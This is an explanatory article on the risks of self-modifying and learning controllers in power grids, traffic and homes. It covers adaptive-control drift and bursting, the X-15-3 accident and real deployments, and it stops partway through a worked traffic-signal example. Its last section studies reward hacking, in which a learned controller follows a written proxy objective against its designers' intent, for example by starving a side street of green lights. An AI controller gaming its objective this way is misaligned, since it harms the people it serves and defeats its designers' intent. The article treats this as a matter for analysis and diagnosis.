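# The risks of self-modifying AI controllers in power grids, transport and homes

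## What learning controllers are and where they are used

A controller is the part of a system that reads measurements and determines what the equipment does next. Engineers call the equipment the plant, and it may be a generator, a road junction or a house. For most of the twentieth century, a controller was a relay or, later, a few lines of arithmetic, and its behaviour changed little over the years. A learning controller gets part of its behaviour from data. Some learning controllers stop changing before they are installed, while others keep changing in service. Self-modification means that a system changes its own parameters, code, structure or learning rule without a person making each change.

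The main worry about such controllers is drift, a gradual departure of behaviour from design intent. Design intent is what the designers meant the controller to achieve and the limits they meant it to respect, written down or not. A model that never changes can still drift when its surroundings change, but self-modification adds another source of drift. It also means that the controller may change after engineers have tested it and signed it off, whereas they are used to approving systems that stay the same.

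### The control loop

A thermostat set to 20 °C reads the air temperature, switches the boiler on if the air is colder than 19.5 °C and off if it is warmer than 20.5 °C, and then reads the temperature again. This repeating cycle of measuring, deciding and acting is called a control loop. The thermostat uses two thresholds because a single one would make the boiler switch on and off every few moments. Because the radiators stay hot after the boiler stops, the room keeps warming past 20.5 °C. How far it overshoots depends on the house as much as on the thermostat, so the same device can work well in one home and badly in another.

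Voltage control on the grid works the same way on a larger scale. Voltage falls along a power line as customers draw current, and a regulator at the substation corrects it by moving a switch between contacts, or taps, on a transformer winding. A common American design has 32 steps of five-eighths of one per cent each, enough to raise or lower the voltage by ten per cent. Suppose an engineer sets it to hold 120 volts within a band two volts wide, with a delay of 30 seconds. If the reading stays below 119 or above 121 volts for half a minute, the regulator moves one step, about 0.75 volts, and measures again. With a band narrower than one step, it could switch back and forth across the target indefinitely. With no delay, it would react every time a large motor started nearby and wear out its contacts. Thousands of customers, rooftop solar panels and often other regulators further down the line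 also change the voltage.

Where stepping or on-off switching is too coarse, most industrial loops use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Write e for the error, the target minus the measurement. The output is then

u = K_p·e + K_i·∫e dt + K_d·(de/dt)

so the controller responds to the present error, to the error accumulated so far and to the speed at which the error is changing. The three multipliers K_p, K_i and K_d are the gains. The output u moves from second to second, while the gains stay where an engineer left them. People often blur this when they call a product "adaptive". A controller whose output varies with conditions is just doing its job; it is learning only if the rule that turns measurements into outputs changes as well.

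Reinforcement learning finds such a rule by trial and error. The learning program, or agent, observes the state of the plant, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. For a heating controller, the reward at each step might be r = −(cost of the energy used) − λ·(degrees away from the setting), where the designer chooses the weight λ. The rule that turns measurements into actions is called the policy, and is often a neural network. The aim of training is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count a little less. The agent tries actions, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards those that led to higher rewards, so nobody has to label the right action in advance. Because trying actions on a live substation is expensive and sometimes dangerous, engineers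 usually train the policy in a simulator. When they install it, they can freeze it or let the updates continue.

### The layers of industrial control

Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office computing. Plants arrange OT in layers, usually described by the Purdue model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, describes how AI is or could be used in each layer.

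Level 0 holds field devices such as sensors, valves, motors and switches. Level 1 holds the local controllers, typically programmable logic controllers, which are small rugged computers that each run one process. The voltage regulator belongs here. Level 2 holds the supervisory software and operators' screens for a whole process or production line. Level 3 holds the software and screens for a whole site, along with historians, which are databases of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

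According to CISA and its partners, some modern Level 1 controllers run lightweight predictive models for jobs such as spotting anomalies, balancing load or holding a known safe state. Training is finished before these models are installed. At Levels 2 and 3, models typically warn of failing equipment, predict when maintenance will be needed or make recommendations to operators. Large language models are mostly found on business networks, where they often work on data exported from the lower levels. The agencies list potential uses alongside established ones, so their account shows where AI can be used but not where it is already running.

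The layers also differ in speed. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a common split on the grid in which slower cloud-based models handle day-ahead planning and faster models embedded in devices make fine adjustments in real time. People have hours to notice a mistake in the plan, but they may not have that long to notice one inside a local controller.

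Homes have no such layering. A manufacturer's server, which in a factory would sit on the business network, can send instructions straight to a thermostat or a battery, with no control room and usually no engineer in between.

### Degrees of change

Controllers learn to different degrees. The table sets out six, with the typical approval arrangements for each, though individual sites vary considerably.

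| Degree | What changes | Who approves a change | How often changes come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Nothing, until an engineer resets it | The plant's engineers, one change at a time | Every few years |
| Scheduled settings | The controller switches between settings that engineers prepared | Engineers approve the whole schedule beforehand | Switches several times a day; new schedules every few months or years |
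| Self-tuning parameters | A few numbers in a known equation | Nobody approves each change; engineers approve the tuning rule and its bounds | Every few seconds or minutes |
| Periodic retraining and remote updates | The whole model or software version | The vendor, the operator or both, release by release | Every few weeks or months, sometimes longer |
| Online learning | The parameters of a learned model, possibly millions of them | Nobody approves each change; someone approves the learning rule | Anything from seconds to days |
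| Rewriting of code or structure | The program, the network's layout or the learning rule itself | A reviewer, an automatic test or nobody | No established rhythm |

Scheduled settings are common and have been used for a long time. The controller switches only between settings that engineers specified in advance. For example, a city may run one traffic-signal plan for the morning peak and another for the night, and a boiler may use one set of PID gains at low load and another at full load.

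Engineers schedule a controller's gains for particular operating conditions, and when a plant leaves those conditions the gains no longer suit it. A self-tuning controller uses its own measurements to estimate how the plant is now responding and recalculates its parameters to match. Strictly, this is a small case of online learning, which means changing a model's parameters during operation using the data that operation produces. But engineers can inspect self-tuning more easily than online learning in a neural network, because it adjusts a few numbers with known meanings in an equation that somebody wrote, whereas the network's weights have no individual meaning.

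Periodic retraining produces a frozen model, whose parameters do not change between approved releases. It is not always clear who approves those releases. Stewart and colleagues note that smaller utilities tend to buy products with the AI already built in and often lack the bargaining power to have the provider adjust them. In that case the vendor effectively decides when the controller changes. Homeowners have usually agreed to automatic updates at installation and hear little about them afterwards. If a vendor's servers retrain a model every night and install it without human review, this is a slow form of online learning.

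### Power grids and plants in late 2026

Most models now running in infrastructure probably stay fixed between releases. This judgment is based on how vendors and operators describe their systems, since few publish enough detail to check a particular installation. It helps to ask separately whether each deployment advises a person or acts on equipment, and whether it still learns.

In grid control rooms, the software mostly advises operators. Stewart and colleagues describe a pilot of an assistant named Genie at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid. Genie helps operators work through outage reports that they otherwise sift by hand, often under time pressure. Stewart and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for grid control only as something researchers have studied, with uses such as adjusting generators to hold the grid's frequency, charging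 and discharging batteries, and switching lines. They judge that the industry remains cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation because of safety concerns.

Nothing published in 2026 suggests that this has changed much. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that in July the US Department of Energy was funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. The same month, *SwRI, SMU to develop AI controller for microgrids* (Power Progress, 2026) described a controller that two Texas institutions are developing, on a grant of $129,842, for a small local grid with battery and hydrogen storage. The controller will learn on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the equipment updated with live data, and then run against real hardware on SwRI's campus. The project is at an early stage and still some way from use in a utility's control room.

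There are exceptions. Stewart and colleagues cite Entergy Louisiana as a success for closed-loop optimisation, in which the software's output goes back into the plant without a person in between. The utility's system uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failure, then either dispatches a crew, which is advice that people carry out, or reconfigures the network automatically, which is control. They credit the automatic rerouting of power and isolation of problems with the results, reportedly 536 outages prevented, but do not make clear whether the model keeps learning. They also describe fire-detection systems near Californian power lines that can trigger the shutdown of a line when a model flags high risk. These systems take a single drastic action rather than controlling the line continuously.

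There are many more devices further out on the network. Itron, a maker of electricity meters, has a platform that supports more than 13 million endpoints and is adding processors that can run AI models in the meter itself. Stewart and colleagues list voltage optimisation among the possible uses, but for now it is only a possibility.

The clearest case of a controller that both acts and changes itself comes from adaptive control, an older branch of engineering. EcoEléctrica is a 540-megawatt gas-fired plant that produces about a fifth of Puerto Rico's electricity. The unit shuts down, or trips, if the water level in its boiler drums strays too far, and this had caused roughly three outages every two years. The plant installed a self-tuning controller, made by ADEX, that estimates in real time how the water level responds and drives the feed pumps and valves accordingly.

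POWER Magazine's *Self-Tuning AI Strengthens Plant and Grid Reliability on Islands* describes how the system responded on 14 November 2022, when a high-voltage line failed and took three generating units out of service. EcoEléctrica's turbines had to change output at up to 300 megawatts a minute. As the self-tuning controller's parameters shifted, its actions became markedly stronger. They stayed that way through the disturbances that followed and returned to their earlier pattern as the plant settled over about four hours. Drum levels stayed within limits. In ordinary operation, swings in level fell by up to 90 per cent in the high-pressure drum and up to 50 per cent in the intermediate one.

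Three ADEX employees and two of the plant's managers wrote that account, so it is not an independent test. An operations supervisor's opinion that the event "would have likely tripped the drums" under the old controls is informed, but nobody could repeat the same fault to check it. The account is still good evidence that a controller that retunes itself without anyone approving each change ran on equipment an island's grid depends on, years before the current interest in AI agents.

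At least one large energy site also uses reinforcement learning. Aramco and the Japanese automation firm Yokogawa have put several learned agents in control of a unit that strips acid gases from natural gas at the Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers first trained and tested the agents in a detailed simulator, then introduced them one subsection at a time and left the plant's existing safety interlocks in place. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* gives the companies' own preliminary figures, which are savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5 per cent in power.

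It is unclear from the published description whether the Fadhili agents still learn. They are described as adapting to situations that were not in their training. This could mean that a frozen policy copes well with new conditions, or that the policy keeps changing in service, which would need very different oversight.

Google first used machine-learning models to recommend cooling settings to operators in its data centres. In 2018 it announced that a newer version was controlling the cooling equipment directly. Every five minutes, that system took readings from thousands of sensors and chose the actions that its neural networks predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. It then passed those actions to the local control system, which checked them again. Operators could take back control at any time. Google has not made public how often it retrains the models today or who approves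 the retrained versions.

Learning controllers are also spreading to ordinary buildings. RAND, an American policy research institute, studied two kinds of AI that have recently begun to be used, one that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings and one that shifts electricity use to cheaper hours. In its model of one very cold week in Europe, the building controllers more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent. Load shifting had little effect on prices but smoothed demand. These benefits are simulated, but they explain why the products sell.

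### Roads and airspace

Adaptive traffic signals change their timings without human approval. The two best-known systems, SCOOT from Britain and SCATS from Australia, date from the 1970s. Both count vehicles with detectors in or near the road and keep adjusting how long each green light lasts and how the lights at neighbouring junctions are coordinated. In their classic form neither system learns, because the rule that computes the timings stays as the engineers configured it. Newer products do use machine learning, but vendors seldom make clear whether the learning continues after installation. Google's Green Light analyses driving patterns and suggests timing changes, which a city's engineers can adopt or ignore.

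Route guidance in phones and cars is formally advice too, since drivers can ignore it. But when a large share of drivers on a road follow the same suggestion, the app has some of the effect of a traffic signal. The app uses live traffic data in its forecasts, and the companies retrain the underlying models on a schedule they do not publish.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, also uses a tool in an advisory role. On 21 September 2026 it began limited use of SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), a planning tool, around Washington's three main airports. On 10 November it extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, which handle high-altitude traffic. The tool combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity. FedScoop's *FAA unveils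 AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* quotes the agency's aim of planning "hours, days and even weeks ahead". Air Space Intelligence builds SMART under a twelve-year contract worth nearly $876 million.

Several groups of people handle each recommendation, according to Pope (2026) in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*. Specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send a proposal to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia. The command centre forwards it to the facility responsible for that airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on it, so people close the control loop. Human air traffic controllers keep their authority over the distance between aircraft. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the software runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief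 Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

There is little evidence on how well SMART works. By 10 November the FAA credited it with helping to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is between three and four flights a day over the 50 days since the launch. Twenty-four House Democrats objected that the national expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that officials have said phased testing and staff training came before the expansion. But in December Bedford said validation with the airlines was still under way, and when a congressman pressed him for the benchmarks that would show the tool was ready to expand, he named none.

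The controllers' union told NPR that it had no part in the design, testing or implementation (WWNO, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026). The FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor to the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*.

Whether SMART learns in service is not public. Davis describes it as predictive machine learning, not the generative kind used in chatbots. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, the tool continuously updates its forecasts and recommendations as conditions change. These updates need not involve learning, because a frozen model also produces a new forecast whenever new weather data come in, much as a thermostat responds to a cooling room without changing its thresholds.

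### Homes

Household devices act by default, without anyone reviewing each decision. Google's Nest Learning Thermostat builds a heating schedule from the adjustments people in the house make, and keeps revising it. This is a narrow form of online learning, because the thermostat revises only the schedule, and its method for building schedules changes only when Google sends an update.

The software that controls home batteries and car chargers usually relies on prices and forecasts. It charges when electricity is cheap or the sun is out, and waits or discharges when electricity is expensive. Some of it runs in the device and some on the manufacturer's or energy supplier's servers, and updates arrive over the internet. For most products, it is unclear from public material whether the software uses a learned model or a fixed optimisation rule, or how often the model or rule changes. One battery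 has little effect outside the house, but a single update can reach every unit of the same product at once.

The newest learning controllers are home assistants such as Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home, which use large language models to turn spoken requests into commands for lights, locks and thermostats. The models' parameters are probably fixed between releases, and each company decides when to replace its model. But an assistant can store what it learns about a household, such as who gets up first or which room tends to be cold, and use it in later decisions, so its behaviour can change even while the parameters stay the same.

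## How a controller that tunes itself can become unstable

The self-tuning controller at EcoEléctrica comes from adaptive control, the oldest form of self-modification in working equipment and the one engineers understand best. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) starts with the MIT rule, a tuning method from the 1950s. Later in the timeline, researchers developed stability proofs, discovered that controllers with such proofs could still fail, and found fixes. Adaptive control then became widely used in industry.

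A controller that tunes itself changes only a few parameters, so people can work out on paper how it fails. This is much harder to do for a neural-network policy.

### Gain and the rule that changes it

An adaptive controller most often changes its feedback gain, which sets how strongly it responds to an error. In the simplest loop, the controller's output is u = −kx, where x is the error and k is the gain. A higher gain usually keeps the controlled system closer to its target, but only up to a point, because real equipment responds with a delay.

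Suppose a controller measures once a second and each correction takes full effect before the next measurement. If each correction removes half the error, the error halves every second. With five times the gain, the correction is two and a half times the error, which leaves an error 1.5 times as large on the other side of the target. Each later correction overshoots by more, so the loop is unstable.

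The right gain also varies with conditions. An aircraft's control surfaces, for example, have much less effect in thin air than in thick air. An adaptive controller adds a second, slower loop around the first that changes k in response to recent errors, instead of following a prepared schedule of gains. The MIT rule does this by shifting each parameter in the direction that would reduce the squared error. For a single gain, the rule is dk/dt = −g·x·(∂x/∂k), where the constant g sets the speed of adaptation.

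### A proof, and a drift that it misses

The following example is an illustration with an invented plant. Time is in seconds, and the equations are

dx/dt = x + u, u = −kx, dk/dt = x²

Any error in this plant grows if left uncontrolled. The controller changes the equation to dx/dt = (1 − k)x, so the error shrinks only when k is above 1. The designer doesn't need to know that threshold, because the third equation raises k as long as there is any error. If x starts at 1 and k at 0, the error grows until k passes 1, then shrinks towards zero as k settles at about 2.4.

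A short proof shows that this always works. The quantity V = x² + (k − 2)² can never be negative, and its rate of change is −2x², so V never rises. This means that neither x nor k can grow without limit, and that x must shrink to zero. Engineers call this a Lyapunov argument, and the proofs for practical adaptive controllers are longer versions of it.

Now add a constant disturbance d = 1, a steady push like the heat that leaks into a cold store:

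dx/dt = x + u + d

The rate of change of V becomes −2x² + 2x, which is positive whenever x is between 0 and 1. So the proof fails when the error is small and the controller appears to be doing well.

Once k is well above 1, the error settles near 1/(k − 1), where the correction balances the push. The error never reaches zero, so the tuning rule never stops raising k. With that error, the rule becomes dk/dt = 1/(k − 1)², so k − 1 grows roughly as the cube root of 3t. After one minute, k is about 6.6 and the error about 0.18. After ten minutes, they are about 13 and 0.08. An operator who watched only the error would therefore think the controller was still improving.

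In theory this could continue forever, but a digital controller acts at intervals and holds its output constant between them. If the interval is 0.1 seconds, each deviation is multiplied over one interval by about 1.105 − 0.105k. The deviation dies away only while that factor lies between −1 and 1, so the upper limit on the gain k is about 20. The gain reaches that limit when 3t is about 19³, or 6,859, which is after about 38 minutes.

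Just before that, the error is about 0.05, the smallest of the run. Once the gain k reaches 21, every deviation comes back a tenth of a second later with the opposite sign and 10 per cent larger. The gain cannot fall, because x² is never negative, and larger swings make the gain rise faster. No part of the system has failed, and the disturbance is the same as in the first minute.

### The counterexamples of 1985

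A result of this kind troubled adaptive control researchers in the early 1980s. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) reports simulations of algorithms with published stability proofs, run on plants that slightly violated the proofs' assumptions.

The proofs required the designer to know an upper bound on the plant's order, which is roughly the number of separate lags in it. The designer also had to know the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of those lags between a command and its effect on the measurement. No designer can know a real plant's relative degree for certain, because pipes flex, sensors lag, and the model always leaves out some fast behaviour, which engineers call unmodelled dynamics. Real plants also have disturbances that nobody can measure.

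Rohrs and colleagues tested a controller designed for a plant with a single lag, but their plant also had a faster, heavily damped pair of lags. In one run, the target was constant and a disturbance of size 0.5 varied as a sine wave at 8 radians per second. The output appeared to settle into a small steady ripple, but one of the controller's two gains kept drifting until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance of 3.0 with a target of zero caused the same slow drift and instability, as in the illustration above.

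The time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, so smaller disturbances only postponed the failure. The illustration follows the same law, so doubling d cuts the 38 minutes to under ten. Reducing a lasting disturbance by filtering therefore delays instability but doesn't prevent it.

A controller that tunes itself can become unstable because its tuning rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the product over time. If the error and the signal both contain a wave of the same frequency, their product usually has a constant part (sin² averages one half), and the sum of a constant grows without limit. Every algorithm considered in the paper has this arrangement.

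They also found that the system could fail faster. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's response lagged by half a cycle, and adding a sine wave of that frequency to the target set off an oscillation that grew until the system was unstable. A slightly larger wave at 8 radians per second did not make the system unstable.

These results came from simulations of the algorithms as described in the literature. The paper recommended using them only where engineers could guarantee stability in some other way, for instance by switching to a backup controller known to be stable. In similar work the same year, Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described the slow instability as a new phenomenon that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters. A fixed controller can be unstable, but it cannot work well for half an hour and then tune itself into instability.

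### Quiet data and sudden bursts

The Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström offered a different explanation in a commentary that the journal printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues. He thought the main problem was that the controller was learning from data with too little information. A signal that varies enough to determine the parameters is called persistently exciting, but a constant target can determine only one parameter. Rohrs's controller was adjusting two, so many pairs of values, all lying along a line, fitted the data equally well, and disturbances could push the controller's pair along that line.

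A second illustration shows why this matters. A unit that can heat or cool keeps a tank at a set temperature. Let y be the tank's temperature above its surroundings and u the unit's power, and suppose that each minute

next y = a·y + b·u

with true values a = 0.9 and b = 0.2. The controller estimates a and b from its readings and then picks the u that should bring y to its target in one step. The tank sits steadily at y = 10 with u = 5. All that those readings reveal is that 10a + 5b = 10. The true values satisfy this equation, but so do a = 0.98 and b = 0.04.

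If the estimates drift to that second pair, the controller still works out a power of 5 and the tank stays at 10, so the drift goes unnoticed. But the estimate of b is now a fifth of its true value, so the controller's response to the next change will be five times too large. If a draught cools the tank by 0.1 degrees, the temperature will overshoot by 0.4 degrees a minute later, then undershoot by 1.6 and overshoot by 6.4.

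During these swings, the readings vary enough to determine both a and b, so the estimates return to roughly the right values and the loop settles. The readings then stop varying much, and the estimates can start to drift again. Engineers call this pattern bursting, and Anderson described it in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). It is hard to diagnose because the controller's parameters may be fine by the time an engineer looks at them.

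Later work suggests that a better estimator would not solve the problem. *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* (1997) derives a limit on how well a wide class of estimation methods can perform in the worst case when excitation is too low and there are disturbances. Espana and Praly (1993) connect the study of intermittent bursts with chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting point lead to very different behaviour. If a particular controller behaves that way, engineers would have trouble predicting when its next burst will come.

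The obvious cure is to keep the plant moving enough that its signals give the controller useful information. Åström's *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) found that this condition, called persistent excitation, plays a major role in these failures, and his commentary suggests monitoring it. When the signals carry too little information, the controller can add small test movements or stop adapting, which he compared to the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data."

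Rohrs and colleagues accepted that excitation helps but warned that it is not a complete solution. The test signals have to be strong enough, and of low enough frequency, to outweigh the disturbances, and even then the system may tolerate only a very small modelling error. Test movements also disturb the supply and wear out valves and switches, which is a problem for the operators of a boiler or a substation, who want steady running.

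### Three repairs and their price

During the 1980s engineers developed several changes to the tuning rule that stop the drift. The first illustration (dk/dt = x², d = 1) shows what the three standard changes do.

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small. If k stays fixed whenever x is within 0.2 of zero, the gain stops rising at 6, safely below the limit of 20. However, a permanent error of 0.2 remains because the controller no longer adapts to reduce it. The designer also has to know roughly how large the disturbances will be. With d = 4, k would have to reach 21 to bring the error down to 0.2, which is past the limit, so the loop would already be unstable.

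Leakage makes the gain decay unless errors keep it up. Changing the rule to

dk/dt = x² − 0.01k

lets k rise only until the two terms balance, which happens near k = 5.3. The error then stays at about 0.23, more than four times as large as it was just before the original version failed. Leakage copes with a wider range of disturbances than that dead zone, and with d = 4 the gain settles at about 12. But a disturbance of 10 would still take it to about 22.

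Leakage, a repair for drift, can itself produce a burst. If the disturbance stops, the error vanishes and leakage lowers the gain k from 5.3 to 1 in just under three minutes. The gain keeps falling, and below 1 the controller no longer stabilises the plant. The next small disturbance then grows until the error is large enough to push k back up.

Projection keeps the parameters inside a range that the designer chooses. If k is capped at 15, it climbs to 15 and stays there, with an error of about 0.07. This is the best result of the three, but it depends on the range being safe and staying safe. If a slower computer or a congested network lengthens the control interval from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, the stability limit falls to about 10, and a cap of 15 no longer prevents instability.

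| Repair | Gain with d = 1 | Remaining error | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rises without limit | Shrinks until the loop goes unstable | Any lasting disturbance |
| Dead zone at 0.2 | 6 | 0.2 | A disturbance larger than the designer expected |
| Leakage of 0.01k | About 5.3 | About 0.23 | A very large disturbance, or a long quiet spell |
| Projection, k at most 15 | 15 | About 0.07 | A plant or control interval that changes the safe range |

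All three repairs require some prior knowledge of the plant or its disturbances, although adaptive control was appealing because it required less of it. In exchange, the designer gets a proof that holds under more realistic conditions, though it may not show how much unmodelled behaviour the loop can tolerate. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, dates the foundations of robust adaptive control to the early 1980s but notes that practically useful stability margins remained an open problem long afterwards. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, offers a solution based on projection for linear plants whose internal states can all be measured. This excludes a lot of industrial equipment, which is often nonlinear and has too few sensors.

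### The loss of the X-15-3

People usually illustrate the mathematics with the crash of the X-15-3. The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft that reached 6.7 times the speed of sound and climbed above most of the atmosphere. Of the three built, only the X-15-3 had the MH-96, an adaptive flight control system made by Honeywell. The aircraft broke up in flight on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

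The MH-96 was designed to operate close to instability. It compared the aircraft's rotation with the response of an ideal model and multiplied the difference by a gain. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised this gain until the loop was on the verge of instability and began a slight, sustained oscillation, or limit cycle. A gain changer measured the size of the oscillation and adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset level. The controller could therefore find the highest usable gain at each speed and altitude without needing measurements of either.

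During the system's 65 flights, the gain often differed from that value. Slack in the mechanical linkages could hide the oscillation, so that the gain stayed at its maximum when it should have dropped as the aircraft descended into thicker air. Electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could push the gain too low. Pilots rarely noticed, and NASA judged the X-15-3 better than the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere because it damped unwanted motions sooner on re-entry.

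There had been warnings on two flights, when the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. On one of them, a modest command from the pilot drove the actuators, which move the control surfaces, to their maximum speed. According to NASA, large, slow signals saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation that the gain changer relied on. With no oscillation to measure, the gain changer raised the gain past the critical value.

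Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the last flight almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. Starting one minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on for a computer and the instruments. The nose drifted slowly to the right. Adams had switched his main attitude display to a mode pilots seldom used, and his later control inputs suggest that he was reading it as though it were in the normal mode. Ground controllers kept telling him he was on course.

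At 10:34:01, Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin half a minute later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

### Was adaptation to blame?

In 2008 Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, put much of the blame on the adaptive controller. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and made one control surface 80 per cent less effective to represent the electrical fault. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path and went into a spin, and the gain system went into a limit cycle. They concluded that the MH-96 could not adjust well enough to so large a change and lacked a proof of stability. When they replaced it with a modern adaptive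 controller that had such a proof and a known bound on its parameters, the simulated aircraft completed the manoeuvre.

This simulation shows one way the accident could have happened. The researchers said that recorded flight data were not available, so they worked from the radio transcript and chose the 80 per cent loss themselves. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings before the drift or the recovery from the spin. The new controller passed a test involving the kind of fault they had designed it to handle. Their *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) is more careful and asks how the aircraft and controller "might have led" to the crash.

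NASA's later review, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), used reconstructed flight data as well as simulation. It described electrical, instrument and control failures that together led to the loss of the aircraft. Jeb Orr, the review's technical lead according to the ACGSC, an aerospace control group, analyzed the flight controls separately in 2017. He blamed a design error in the structural filters, which caused problems when the actuators reached their speed limit, and found that the dynamics of adaptation were not a cause of the accident.

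Structural filters remove signals at the frequencies where the airframe vibrates, so that the controller does not shake the aircraft, but they also delay signals at nearby frequencies. In a case NASA described in 1971, engineers found late in development that they needed a much deeper filter to avoid vibration in the tail. The filter's delay caused limit cycles (sustained oscillations), and the engineers had to compromise. An actuator that reaches its speed limit adds more delay. Even with a fixed gain, enough total delay can make each correction arrive after the motion has reversed, which reinforces the oscillation.

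That is compatible with the account by Barshi and colleagues, who included Orr. They attributed the break-up to oscillations that the MH-96 induced, and thought that Adams would probably have prevented them by disengaging it, as he was supposed to do when he changed to manual control. Disengaging the MH-96 would have disabled both the filters and the gain changer, so it could have stopped the oscillation whichever was at fault.

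Some of the disagreement remains. Barshi and colleagues list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor, and the gain was high because the system had set it there. NASA's 1971 report also treated the last flight as another case of a saturation problem NASA had seen before. So adaptation may have helped make the aircraft vulnerable even if, as Orr found, the dynamics of the adaptation did not cause the instability. Orr's finding still deserves more weight than the 2008 simulation, which depended on an assumed fault.

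The X-15-3 crash is therefore better evidence that a controller running close to its stability limit can lose its remaining margin when an actuator saturates, even after dozens of successful flights. It would be wrong to cite it as a case of a controller tuning itself into a crash. The evidence for slow drift and bursting comes from mathematics and simulation, and it is strong enough without the accident. Engineers who put a self-tuning controller on a turbine or a pump can test it with its real filters and with the actuators at their speed limits. They can also make it disengage automatically, since an operator may have as little time to react as Adams, who had 17 seconds.

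## How a learned controller departs from what its designers intended

A learned controller can depart from its designers' intent while the plant runs smoothly, whereas operators can see a self-tuning loop go unstable because the equipment starts to oscillate. The learned controller's objective may leave out something the designers cared about, conditions may now differ from those in its training data, or further learning may have made it worse at something it used to do well. Each problem needs a different repair, and the wrong repair can do harm. For example, retraining a controller whose objective is wrong tends to make it pursue that objective more effectively.

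### A test for the cause

Suppose a learned traffic-signal controller has begun to keep drivers on a side street waiting for ten minutes. The engineers have its logs, a simulator and a copy of the policy they approved. They can start by comparing the reward the controller earned with the reward it would have earned under the same conditions by doing what the designers wanted. If the unwanted behaviour earns more, the fault is in the objective.

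If the wanted behaviour would have earned more reward, the controller is failing at its own objective. The engineers then run the approved copy and the current policy in the simulator, once under the original test conditions and once under recent ones.

| What the engineers find | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The unwanted behaviour earns the higher reward | The objective omits something | Change the reward |
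| The approved copy does well in the old conditions and badly in the recent ones | The world has moved | Retrain on recent data |
| In the old conditions, the approved copy does well and the current policy badly | Further learning has overwritten earlier competence | Retrain with the old cases included |

A frozen model cannot fail in the last way, because its current version is the approved one. Several causes can be present at once. The test is only as accurate as the simulator, which may be out of date.

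*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) distinguishes the true reward, which captures what people want, from the proxy reward, which they write down. It defines the pair as "hackable" if the proxy favours one policy over another while the true reward favours the reverse. Almost all simplified objectives are hackable by this definition, so the practical risk depends on whether training will find a policy that the proxy wrongly favours.

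### How minimising delay can starve a side street

In an invented example, a busy main road meets a quiet side street. Cars arrive on the main road at 0.8 a second and leave a queue there at one a second. Each green light for the side street stops the main road for 20 seconds, which also gives pedestrians time to cross it. Sixteen cars queue up during the stop, and because more arrive while they are leaving, the queue takes another 80 seconds to clear. Main-road drivers lose a total of 800 car-seconds (half of 16 cars × 100 seconds).

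On the side street, a car arrives at random every 200 seconds on average. A detector counts the waiting cars, and the controller chooses the number n at which the light changes. Its reward each second is minus the number of cars waiting at the junction. Over time this adds up to the total delay, so the controller that earns the most reward is the one with the lowest average delay. For each side-street car, the total delay on both roads is

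800/n + 100·(n − 1)

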